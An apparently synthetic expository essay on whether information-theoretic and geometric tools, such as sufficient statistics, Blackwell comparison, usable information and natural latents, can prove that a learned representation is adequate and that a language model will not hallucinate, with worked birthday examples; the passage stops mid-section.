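# Can information theory and geometry prove that a learned representation is adequate and that a generative model will not hallucinate?

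## What the question asks

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and then draws new text, images or actions from it. Large language models produce text one word or word fragment at a time. The model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and its later steps depend on the prompt only through those numbers. Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Geometry describes how far apart the representations of different inputs are, how many dimensions they occupy, and what kind of surface they lie on. Researchers have used both to prove theorems about trained models. The most important conclusions for anyone who relies on such a model would be that the representation has kept what the task needs and that the output is never false.

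In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Two faults could explain such an answer. The network's representation, meaning its internal numbers, may contain no information about the date, in which case no later step could have recovered it. Or the representation may contain the date, and the steps that turn it into text may have introduced the error.

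### Two claims, neither of which implies the other

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) formally defines the two parts of a predictor. A representation is a function h that sends each input x to an internal value z = h(x). A head is a function c that sends z to an action, so the predictor computes c(h(x)). In a classifier, the action is a label. In a generative model, we can treat the action as a probability distribution over responses, from which the program samples.

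If z contains the correct birthday but the head always prints the day after, every answer is false even though the representation lacks nothing. Conversely, Kalai and colleagues point out that a degenerate model that answers "I don't know" to every prompt makes no errors. Its representation could be the same constant for every name. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) gives a less trivial example, in which a generator avoids falsehoods by repeating random sentences from a truthful training set but never produces anything new.

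The day-after head is artificial, but real networks show a milder version of the same mismatch. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions (on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors) to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a small linear classifier that takes the model's internal values for a question and a candidate answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to add the true answer to the list of candidates before the probe could score it. The result therefore shows that the internal values separate a true answer from false ones once somebody has proposed it, but not that the model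 has the answer ready beforehand.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models by their outputs alone, without examining activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking", meaning intermediate text before the answer. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but did not directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out some of the knowledge that seems reachable only through a model's internals. Work with probes also suggests that models can encode answers they fail to give. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists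 several studies that read the correct answer from internal states when the output was wrong.

### Measuring what a representation keeps

Claims about what a representation keeps need a unit. The entropy of an uncertain quantity Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

in bits. If all 365 dates are equally likely, a birthday has an entropy of log₂ 365, or 8.51 bits. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which another quantity X removes:

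I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average entropy left after one learns X. The month of birth removes 3.58 of the 8.51 bits and leaves 4.93, the uncertainty about the day.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the data follow p. If a person's birthday is certainly 14 October, a model that gives that date probability 1/4 has a divergence of 2 bits from the truth. The divergence is 8.51 bits if the model gives the date probability 1/365, and infinite if it gives probability zero. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the 1/4 example makes the divergence infinite, because the model gives positive probability to dates whose true probability is zero. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution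 of Y given x and the overall distribution of Y, averaged over x.

The data-processing inequality puts a ceiling on every representation. Suppose that Z is computed from X alone, perhaps with some added random noise that has nothing to do with Y. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof uses two ways of splitting the information that X and Z jointly carry about Y, as I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) or as I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). I(Z;Y|X) is zero because Z depends only on X and irrelevant noise, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Equality holds exactly when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, meaning that the input contains no information about the target beyond what the representation already provides.

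If the input in the birthday case is a record with the full date and the representation keeps only the month, the information about the birthday drops from 8.51 bits to 3.58. The best possible head can then only guess a day within the right month, so it is correct 12 times in 365, or 3.3% of the time. Making the head bigger or training it longer can't raise that accuracy. A web search would help, but only by adding information to the input X, so the inequality still holds.

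The inequality does not account for the work of extracting information from a representation. A representation that only copies a person's name retains all the information about the birthday, provided the name identifies one person, but a head with no table of birthdays cannot turn the name into a date. The inequality also limits how often a head can be right, but it does not force the head to be wrong, because a model with no information about a birthday can still abstain. Proving anything about whether the model outputs a falsehood instead requires a definition of falsehood.

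### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use a definition made for proofs. They divide the plausible responses into a set E of errors and a set V of valid responses, with no overlap. A hallucination is an output in E, and the error rate of a model p̂ is the probability it gives to that set:

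err = p̂(E).

For one person and a fixed date format, E contains 364 wrong dates, and V contains the right date and "I don't know". If a model assigns probability 0.6 to the right date, 0.1 to "I don't know" and a total of 0.3 to the wrong dates, its error rate is 0.3. Wu and colleagues define their hallucination rate in nearly the same way, as the probability that an output falls outside a set T of facts.

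Neither definition settles what belongs in E, and people who study hallucination disagree about it. The main distinction, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) both draw, is between factuality, where the output conflicts with the world, and faithfulness, where it departs from the prompt or a supplied source. An output can fail on one and not the other. For example, if a biography misprints its subject's birthday, a summary that repeats the date is false but faithful to the source, and silently correcting the date would make the summary true but unfaithful.

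*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about Sherlock Holmes to show that researchers can disagree about what counts as a hallucination. A passage says that Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not. The term began in machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and later spread to fluent text that is wrong about the world.

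Dividing hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic doesn't help much, because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source (the source puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but the summary puts it in Rome) and extrinsic if it adds a claim for which the source gives no evidence. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2025 preprint, call a hallucination extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality.

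Definitions of hallucination also differ on claims that nobody can check. Suppose a model supplies a birthday for a medieval farmer who left no record. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* would count this as a factuality hallucination because the claim looks factual but cannot be verified. Liu and colleagues would label the claim "unknown", and they count an output as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false.

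A proof therefore has to begin by fixing the set E, because p̂(E) has no value until then. For example, the error rate for the summary with the misprinted birthday changes from 0 to 1 when the reference changes from the biography to the civil register. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify the reference used to decide what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. They question what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations measures without this information.

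Theorists mostly leave the set abstract instead. Kalai and colleagues do so explicitly, to avoid problems of definition, and Wu and colleagues observe that often no characterisation of the valid outputs exists. A theorem stated this way holds for any E that meets its premises, but anyone applying it to an actual model must decide which outputs belong to E. This is easy for birthdays in a fixed format but harder for free text, where someone has to decide whether "sometime in autumn", which is true of Kalai's birthday, counts as an answer.

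Hallucination can mean a false output or, under another common definition, an output that isn't grounded in the training data. Kalai and colleagues note that their lower bound on errors holds under both definitions, because they assume the training data contains no errors, so a false output cannot be grounded in it.

### Five kinds of guarantee

"Never", like "false", needs a careful definition. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, remark that a model which gives every string a positive probability, as language models commonly do, must hallucinate with positive probability. A program that samples from the model's full distribution therefore cannot meet a literal standard of "never", but one that always prints the single most probable response might. Theorems replace "never" with a statement of which cases they cover. In the table, err(c) is the probability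 that the response to the prompt c is in E, and ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance.

| Guarantee | Formal statement | In the birthday case, with ε = 1% and δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | err(c) ≤ ε for every prompt c | Whoever the user asks about, the chance of a wrong date is at most 1% |
| Population | The average of err(c) over the true distribution of prompts is at most ε | Of all birthday questions that users ask, at most 1% get a wrong date |
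| High probability | With probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, the average error is below ε | At least 95% of possible training samples yield a model with an average error below 1% |
| Finitely many mistakes | There is a time t* after which no output lies in E | As true examples keep arriving, the wrong dates stop at some point |
| One network | A statement about fixed weights, on listed inputs or recorded outputs | This model gave no wrong date for these 500 names |

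An every-input guarantee and a population guarantee differ most on rare cases. Suppose users ask about 10,000 people equally often, and the model is always wrong about one of them. The population error is 0.01%, which most buyers would accept, but the every-input guarantee fails. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, likewise find that, for the adequacy of representations, a rare state can rule out a guarantee for every state while adding little to the average loss. A population guarantee also depends on the distribution of inputs. Gumaan, who defines hallucination risk as the probability of a hallucination on a random input, notes that the risk may be low for familiar inputs and higher for questions that differ from the training data.

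A high-probability guarantee contains two small numbers that are easy to confuse. Wu and colleagues require that the hallucination rate reach ε with probability at most δ over the draw of the training set. ε limits how often the trained model errs, and δ limits the chance that an unlucky training set produces a model that misses that limit. Test samples support the same kind of statement. If a model answers 3,000 independently drawn birthday questions without error, we can be 95% confident that its population error rate is below about 0.1%, but this does not tell us whether it will answer correctly for any particular name.

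The finite-mistakes guarantee applies to a learner that receives true examples one after another and must keep producing outputs. It is stronger than the other guarantees in one respect, because the learner makes no errors after some time t*. But the definition puts no limit on t*, so a learner can output a million wrong birthdays first and still satisfy it. The definition also provides no signal when t* has passed.

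Guarantees about a single network are the most concrete but the narrowest. Li and Shen audited a controller that uses the governing policy and two on/off features of a language model's activations to decide whether the model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. For 96 recorded situations with SmolLM2, they computed the lowest average loss that any controller with these inputs could reach, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one set of features, it was 0.1166 higher than the lowest loss achievable with full information, and with another set it was 0.1082 higher. These figures are exact for the recorded responses and their human ratings, but they do not extend to new responses.

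Most evidence from probes is also local in this way. Sevetlidis explains that a successful probe shows that one class of predictors could read a variable from a representation, given one sample and one fitting procedure. A failed probe is harder to interpret because the information may be absent, the probe too weak, the sample too small or the fitting poor. The 9% that Gekhman and colleagues report is therefore a finding about three networks and four kinds of fact. A theorem about adequacy over a whole population would need premises that no probe can establish.

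## When a representation keeps everything the task needs

In 1922, the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out when a summary of some data can replace the data. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. To estimate the bias, a statistician can discard the order of the flips and keep only the number of heads, because every arrangement of, say, 612 heads is equally likely whatever the bias. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Formally, a function T of the data X is sufficient for an unknown parameter θ if the distribution of X given T is the same for every θ. Jerzy Neyman's factorisation criterion makes this easy to check. T is sufficient if we can write the probability of the data as

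p(x|θ) = g(T(x), θ) · k(x),

so that the factor containing θ depends on the data only through T. A sequence of n flips with m heads has probability θᵐ(1−θ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, which depends on the sequence only through m.

For a learned representation Z = h(X), the target Y takes the place of the parameter, and the criterion becomes

I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

A representation Z keeps everything needed to predict the target Y from the input X when P(Y|X) = P(Y|Z) with probability 1. This is the equality case of the data-processing inequality. Sevetlidis points out that Fisher and Neyman considered a family of distributions, one for each θ, whereas a supervised learning problem has one fixed joint distribution of inputs and targets.

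A sufficient representation can still contain a lot that is irrelevant to Y. It is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient representation. The function that sends each input x to the distribution P(Y|x) is minimal because it merges two inputs exactly when they lead to the same prediction. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the possible savings with n flips of a fair coin, which take n bits to store, while the number of heads takes only on the order of log n. For 1,000 flips, that is about 6 bits instead of 1,000.

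### Enough for which loss?

Whether a representation has kept enough depends on how we score the predictions. Take two equally likely inputs, a and b, where Y = 1 with probability 0.55 for a and 0.95 for b. A representation that merges them is constant, so it carries 0 bits about Y. The best prediction from it is a probability of 0.75, which has an average log loss of 0.8113 bits. The best prediction from the original input X has an average log loss of 0.6396 bits. Merging the inputs therefore raises the average loss by 0.172 bits, which is all the information that X had about Y.

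Merging a and b does not increase the zero-one loss, which only counts wrong guesses, because the best guess is Y = 1 for both inputs. That guess is wrong 45% of the time for a and 5% of the time for b, so the error rate is 25% with or without the merger.

David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, from the early 1950s, removes the dependence on the loss by considering every loss at once. In his sense, an experiment is anything that produces an observation whose distribution depends on an unknown state, here Y. One experiment is at least as informative as another if its observation allows decisions that are at least as good, whatever the loss and the prior probabilities of Y. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone with the first observation can imitate the second experiment by adding noise to it, without knowing Y. If I(X;Y|Z) = 0, someone who has only Z can imitate X by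 drawing a fake input from the distribution of X given Z. Conversely, if such an imitation is possible, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y), and the criterion holds. The classical criterion is therefore the right one for a representation that has to serve every loss.

We don't need log loss to show that the constant representation of a and b fails this test. Suppose that a wrong "yes" has a loss of 1 and a wrong "no" has a loss of 1/3. The better answer is then "no" for a, with an expected loss of 0.183, and "yes" for b, with an expected loss of 0.05, for an average of 0.117. When the representation merges a and b, either answer has an expected loss of 0.25. This loss function allows the same answers as zero-one loss and changes only the penalty for a wrong "no".

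Blackwell's comparison gives a yes or a no, but a trained network will hardly ever pass it exactly. Lucien Le Cam's deficiency measures how badly the best imitation fails:

δ = min over imitations K, max over y, of ‖K(Z given y) − P(X|y)‖.

Here, K(Z given y) is the distribution of the fake inputs when Y = y, and the double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If δ ≤ ε, then for every loss between 0 and 1 and every predictor that uses X, some head on Z, possibly randomised, has an expected loss at most ε higher for each value of Y. In the example, input a has probability 0.367 when Y = 1 and 0.9 when Y = 0. Merging the inputs makes Z constant, so the best imitation outputs a with probability 0.633 for both values of Y, which is off by 0.267 in each case. Merging therefore raises the expected loss by at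 most 0.267 for any loss between 0 and 1. With the penalties of 1 and 1/3 for the two kinds of error, the increase is 0.133.

Somebody who deploys a model for one purpose may not care about every loss. Sevetlidis fixes a single one and asks whether the representation supports the best possible decisions under it. For each input x, a Bayes action is an action with the lowest expected loss given x. A representation h is Bayes-sufficient if some head c picks a Bayes action with probability 1. The factorisation lemma restates this: h is Bayes-sufficient if and only if at least one optimal predictor f* has the form

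f*(X) = c(h(X)).

One such predictor is enough, which matters when actions tie for best. If actions 1 and 2 tie for best on one input and only action 1 is best on another, the representation may merge the two inputs, because the head can choose action 1 for both.

If the best action is always unique, we can sort the inputs into groups that share a best action. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the Bayes quotient. A representation is Bayes-sufficient exactly when it never merges inputs from different groups (ignoring sets of probability zero), and it is minimal when it also merges everything within each group. The groups depend on the loss:

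| Loss | What the representation must determine | Cost of merging a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | The most probable class | 0 |
| Squared loss | The mean of Y given x | 0.04 |
| Brier loss (squared error of a stated probability, for a yes/no target) | P(Y=1 given x) | 0.04 |
| Log loss with finitely many labels | The probability of every label | 0.172 bits |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule (a loss that only the true distribution minimises) | The whole distribution of Y given x | Above 0; the amount depends on the rule |

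Squared and Brier loss coincide here because Y is 0 or 1. For a target with more values, Z needs to keep less information for squared loss than for log loss, since two inputs can give Y the same mean but different spreads. The log-loss row matches the classical criterion because, with the best head, the extra log loss from using Z instead of X is exactly I(X;Y|Z).

The same definition applies to hallucination, but the result depends on the loss assigned to abstaining. If outputs in the error set E have a loss of 1 and all others, including "I don't know", have a loss of 0, then abstaining is a best action for every prompt, and even a constant representation is Bayes-sufficient. If abstaining has a loss of 0.3, a system should answer only when its best answer has a probability above 0.7. It should therefore abstain on a and answer on b, for an average loss of 0.175. If the representation merges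 a and b, the best answer has a probability of 0.75 for both, so the system answers both times and its average loss rises to 0.25. The merged representation, which was adequate for forced guessing, is therefore inadequate when the system can abstain at this loss.

### The raw input is always sufficient

Setting Z to X, or to any reversible scrambling of X, makes I(X;Y|Z) zero for every target. Sufficiency alone therefore does not distinguish a representation that organises the information from one that only copies it. One remedy is to restrict the heads, so that information counts only if a realistic predictor can extract it. The other is to require minimality as well.

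An adequate representation need not be minimal, since surplus information does not lower the best achievable performance. But surplus information can increase the amount of data a head needs. Sevetlidis compared two representations in an artificial problem with ten distinct situations. One recorded only the situation, and the other added an irrelevant variable with seven values, which made 70 combinations. The lowest achievable log loss is 0.5038 nats with either representation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Heads fitted to 10,000 examples reached 0.5043 nats with the first and 0.5073 with the second, because the second head had to estimate a probability for each of the 70 combinations. The difference is small here, though it would presumably grow with the number of irrelevant distinctions.

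Copying causes more trouble when the goal is to learn what a network has computed. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (Kalburge and Lengyel, 2025) examines a claim from neuroscience and machine learning that networks trained to make good estimates come to represent probability distributions without being trained to. Part of the evidence was an experiment by Orhan and Ma. They trained a network to estimate a quantity from two noisy cues, froze its hidden layer and attached that layer to a larger network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally. That requires information about how reliable the first two cues were, so the frozen layer seemed to encode a posterior, the distribution of the unknown quantity given the cues.

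Kalburge and Lengyel observe that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer only repeats the cues, would pass the same test. They call the mistaken inference the readout fallacy. Their alternative, the functional information bottleneck, tests a trained network's hidden layer with two probes, one for recovering the correct posterior and one for reconstructing the raw input. They count the layer as a strong probabilistic representation only if the first probe succeeds and the second does poorly. For comparison, they run both probes on a copycat and on a layer built to encode the posterior.

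The trained networks did not pass. In two static tasks, with 100 simulated input neurons and 200 hidden units, the probes recovered the posterior reasonably well, but they also recovered the input about as well as they did from the copycat. Recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity over 40 time steps discarded some older observations, but less than the optimal filter would. Their posteriors were harder to decode than those of either benchmark. Shrinking the hidden layer from 13 units to 5 did not change this, even though a layer that small cannot store the whole history.

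Kalburge and Lengyel also consider a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep the input as long as a simple linear readout isolates the posterior. The networks did not consistently meet that standard either. The study used small networks and tasks with a known posterior, which the method requires, and its probes only approximate information content. The results count against saying that a network represents its uncertainty just because a probe can decode it. But the networks performed their tasks well, so the results give no reason to call them inadequate for those tasks.

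### Tasks that nobody has named yet

A person's month of birth is sufficient for telling whether their birthday falls in May, but not for finding the day. A representation that is sufficient for one task may be insufficient for another. This matters for general-purpose models because people use them for tasks their developers never listed.

Trained networks often retain information for other tasks anyway, but by accident. Sevetlidis trained image networks on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations, using 277 species in 40 families. A linear probe identified the species correctly 54.2% of the time from a network trained on species, and 42.9% of the time from a network of the same width trained only on families, although the family task never required telling species apart. Narrowing the family network's representation from 512 numbers to 64 reduced the probe's accuracy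 on species to 31.5% without making the network worse at recognising families.

To prove something about future tasks, we have to say what they have in common. Dubois and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, do this by specifying which differences between inputs will never matter. Call two images equivalent if they differ only by, say, a small rotation or a change of brightness. A task belongs to the family if equivalent inputs always give Y the same distribution. Let M(x) be a label for the group of inputs equivalent to x. Recovering M is itself a task in the family, and no other task in it is harder. The reason is that Y depends on X only through M, so the extra log loss from predicting Y with Z instead of X is

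H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(M;Y|Z) ≤ H(M|Z),

with equality when Y = M. If Z determines the group, H(M|Z) is zero and Z is sufficient for every task in the family, including those that nobody has thought of. Storing such a representation takes H(M) bits, and Dubois and colleagues prove that tolerating an extra loss of δ bits on every task saves exactly δ bits of storage.

They also built compressors on this principle. By treating images as equivalent if they would have the same caption, they compressed ImageNet, a standard image collection, to less than a thousandth of the bits JPEG uses, without losing classification accuracy. The guarantee does not cover questions about details that captions leave out, such as the number plate of a parked car.

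Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, add the requirement that simple heads should be able to do the work. They consider linear heads, which separate classes with flat boundaries, and tasks whose labels are fixed within each group. A representation is ideal in their sense if some head solves every task in the family perfectly and if heads fitted to a limited number of labelled examples do as well as possible in the worst case. They prove that this holds if and only if three conditions are met:

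- A linear head can identify the group M(x).
- Equivalent inputs have identical representations.
- The representations span at least K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of groups.

The dimension condition is the least obvious. If a representation places four groups (cats, dogs, oranges and lemons) at the corners of a square, a linear head can identify each one. But if cats and oranges sit at opposite corners, no straight line separates them from dogs and lemons, so a task that pairs the groups this way has no linear solution. In three dimensions, the four groups can form a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of its corners from the rest.

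Even with an ideal representation, the head still has to learn from labelled examples. Dubois and colleagues show that after n examples, the worst-case expected error is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, the chance that a given one of K equally likely groups has not appeared among them. With 1,000 groups, this is 37% after 1,000 examples and 0.7% after 5,000. Merging more inputs into each group lowers this error, as long as the merged inputs share their labels. Changes suggested by the theory raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on TinyImageNet, a smaller image benchmark, but the researchers expect training to fall short of fully ideal representations.

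The weak point of this approach is the choice of family. Brightness probably doesn't matter when classifying animal photographs, but for a chatbot it is hard to name any difference between two prompts that could never affect the right answer to some question. If every difference may matter, each input forms its own group, M(X) is just X, and a representation is sufficient for the whole family only if it keeps the entire input.

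A representation restricted to concepts that people can name may be easier to understand, but it may also lack information the task needs. A concept-based model first predicts features that people understand, such as "has stripes", and then uses them to predict a label. This approach assumes that the concepts are complete, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y (I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0). In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real concept sets usually aren't complete, because annotation is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a later task will need. A model without the concept "has scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles. Researchers in this field generally want to prevent leakage, which is any additional information about the label that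 the concept variables carry. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is often necessary for accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. On a dataset of bird photographs, reducing the number of concepts hurt accuracy most in the models that limited leakage.

### When one model's variables translate into another's

Two models can make the same predictions using different internal variables. To check a model's idea of a birthday against their own, a person needs some assurance that the two correspond. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which they must correspond.

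Their setting has two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the pair with a hidden variable of their own, called a latent. Two properties of a latent Λ matter:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything the two have in common.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

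A latent with both properties is called natural. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us no further information about a distant one.

Suppose X₁ is a person's school record, X₂ is their passport, and the two share only the date of birth. The date is then a natural latent. The month alone is redundant, but it does not mediate, because the documents also agree on the day. The entire passport mediates, but it is not redundant, because nobody can work out the passport number from the school record.

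The central theorem states that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams. A commentary, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, translates the theorem into entropies, and in that form a short proof is possible. Suppose that Λ mediates with an error of at most ε, meaning I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε, and that Λ′ is redundant with an error of at most η, meaning that H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂) are both at most η. Then

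H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;Λ′|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)
≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁)
≤ ε + 2η.

The first step splits the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that knowing X₁ would remove and the part that would remain. The second step holds because X₂ almost determines Λ′, so X₁ can't contain much more information about Λ′ than about X₂.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so hers is a function of his, whichever mediator he chose. Conversely, Bob could have used X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, because each is a mediator, with nothing left to explain once we know it. If Alice wants a guarantee against every possible Bob, both X₁ and X₂ must therefore determine her latent, which is the redundancy condition. In the documents example, any latent that explains why the school record and the passport agree must contain the date of birth.

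The bound is useful when the conditions hold only roughly. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly redundant, because knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

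An exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. Two exam results that are loosely correlated through a student's ability don't meet this condition, because neither result determines the ability.

Wentworth and Lorell have also studied looser, "stochastic" natural latents, which may contain randomness that the observables do not determine. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but their translation guarantees are less clean. In August 2025, they announced a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with a comparable deterministic one, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step of that proof was invalid, and a new proof followed on 11 August 2026.

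The assumptions about Bob are hard to satisfy in real networks. Two language models rarely agree exactly on the probabilities of anything, and no training method ensures that a given internal variable makes two parts of the data independent. The theorem also proves that a translation exists without providing it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The shared predictions may also be false, and the translation would preserve any error both models had learned, such as a wrong birthday.

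### Sufficient under which distribution?

Both I(X;Y|Z) = 0 and Bayes sufficiency are claims about the true joint distribution of inputs and targets. Nobody knows that distribution for all prompts and their correct answers. Sevetlidis could calculate which representations were sufficient in the ten-situation problem because its distribution was artificial. Kalburge and Lengyel kept to simple tasks because they also needed a known distribution.

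Test data can replace some of that knowledge. Suppose a head gets 3% of a large set of fresh questions wrong. If the input always determines the right answer, a perfect predictor would make no errors, so the representation can account for at most about 3 percentage points of error. If the answers are partly random, as with medical outcomes, the 3% might come from unavoidable noise, missing information or a poor head, and we can't separate these using the test without knowing the lowest possible error.

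Rare inputs cause a different problem. In a town where no two residents' names share the same first twelve letters, a representation that keeps only those letters is sufficient for finding birthdays. It stops being sufficient if someone moves in who shares those letters with a resident but has a different birthday, and a sample that doesn't include the newcomer can't show this.

A representation can also stop being sufficient when the distribution changes, even if the network stays the same. Merging a and b was harmless under zero-one loss because Y = 1 was the better guess for both. If the probability that Y = 1 given a drops from 0.55 to 0.45, the better guess for a becomes Y = 0. The best predictor that can tell the inputs apart still has an error rate of 0.25, but the best predictor using the merged representation now has an error rate of 0.30.

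For a language model, Y comes from training text, so a proof about its distribution concerns what documents state, which may be false. If every biography of a person misprints their birthday, a representation can keep the misprint, discard the true date and still satisfy I(X;Y|Z) = 0 exactly.

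## When the information is present but cannot be used

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider someone who has intercepted an opponent's messages, encrypted with a public-key cipher such as RSA. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the original text, because a computer with unlimited time could work out the private key. The ciphertext therefore has as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the original text does. In practice, a reader without the private key still can't predict anything from it.

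Mutual information does not reflect this difference because it stays the same under any invertible map. If t is an invertible map that scrambles X, the data-processing inequality gives I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Since t⁻¹ recovers X from t(X), the same inequality gives I(X;Y) ≤ I(t(X);Y), so the two are equal. An encrypted copy of the input therefore still counts as sufficient for every target.

### Information relative to a reader

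Xu and colleagues restrict what the reader can do. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and returns a probability distribution over Y. The lowest average log losses that V can reach with and without the input are

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)],

H_V(Y|∅) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)],

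and the usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The definition's one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, is that the reader must always be free to ignore the input and give a fixed answer. This ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

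Suppose a representation consists of two independent fair bits, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The representation determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be the set of logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the two bits into a probability. No weighted sum separates (0,1) and (1,0), where Y = 1, from (0,0) and (1,1), where Y = 0. The best logistic regression ignores both bits and gives a probability of 1/2, which has a log loss of 1 bit, so the usable information is 0. If an earlier step computes whether the bits differ and passes on the result as one number, a logistic regression can get as close to certainty as we like, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

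Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues use decryption as an example. If t is the decryption algorithm and V is a class of language-processing functions, then I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0. They see this as a justification for representation learning, because the layers of an image network add no information about the label beyond what the pixels contain, but they make that information easier to extract. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation that encodes the target in a highly non-linear way may have high mutual information with it but low usable information.

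Usable information can also be measured for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes. This pointwise measure compares the probability the best predictor assigns to the true answer with and without the input. If a head assigns a person's true birthday a probability of 1/365 without the name and 1/1,460 with it, the pointwise usable information is log₂(365/1,460) = −2 bits, which means the head's prediction for that person is better without the name.

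Usable information depends on V, the family of predictors allowed to extract it, so anyone who reports it has to justify their choice of V. A language model's later layers can compute much more than a linear classifier can, so the model may still use information in a layer even if linear heads can extract none of it.

### Missing information, weak rules and poor fitting

When a predictor does badly, we would like to know whether to blame the representation, the head or the training. Li and Shen separate these for their controller, which chooses whether a language model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. They compare four average losses, or risks:

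- R_full is the lowest risk for a controller that sees the full state, meaning the situation, the governing policy and the recorded evidence.
- R_Z is the lowest risk for a controller that sees only the representation Z but can use any rule.
- R_D is the lowest risk if the rule must also come from a restricted family D.
- R_fit is the risk of the rule that training produced.

Each restriction can only remove options, so R_full ≤ R_Z ≤ R_D ≤ R_fit. The total excess splits into three gaps:

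R_fit − R_full = (R_Z − R_full) + (R_D − R_Z) + (R_fit − R_D).

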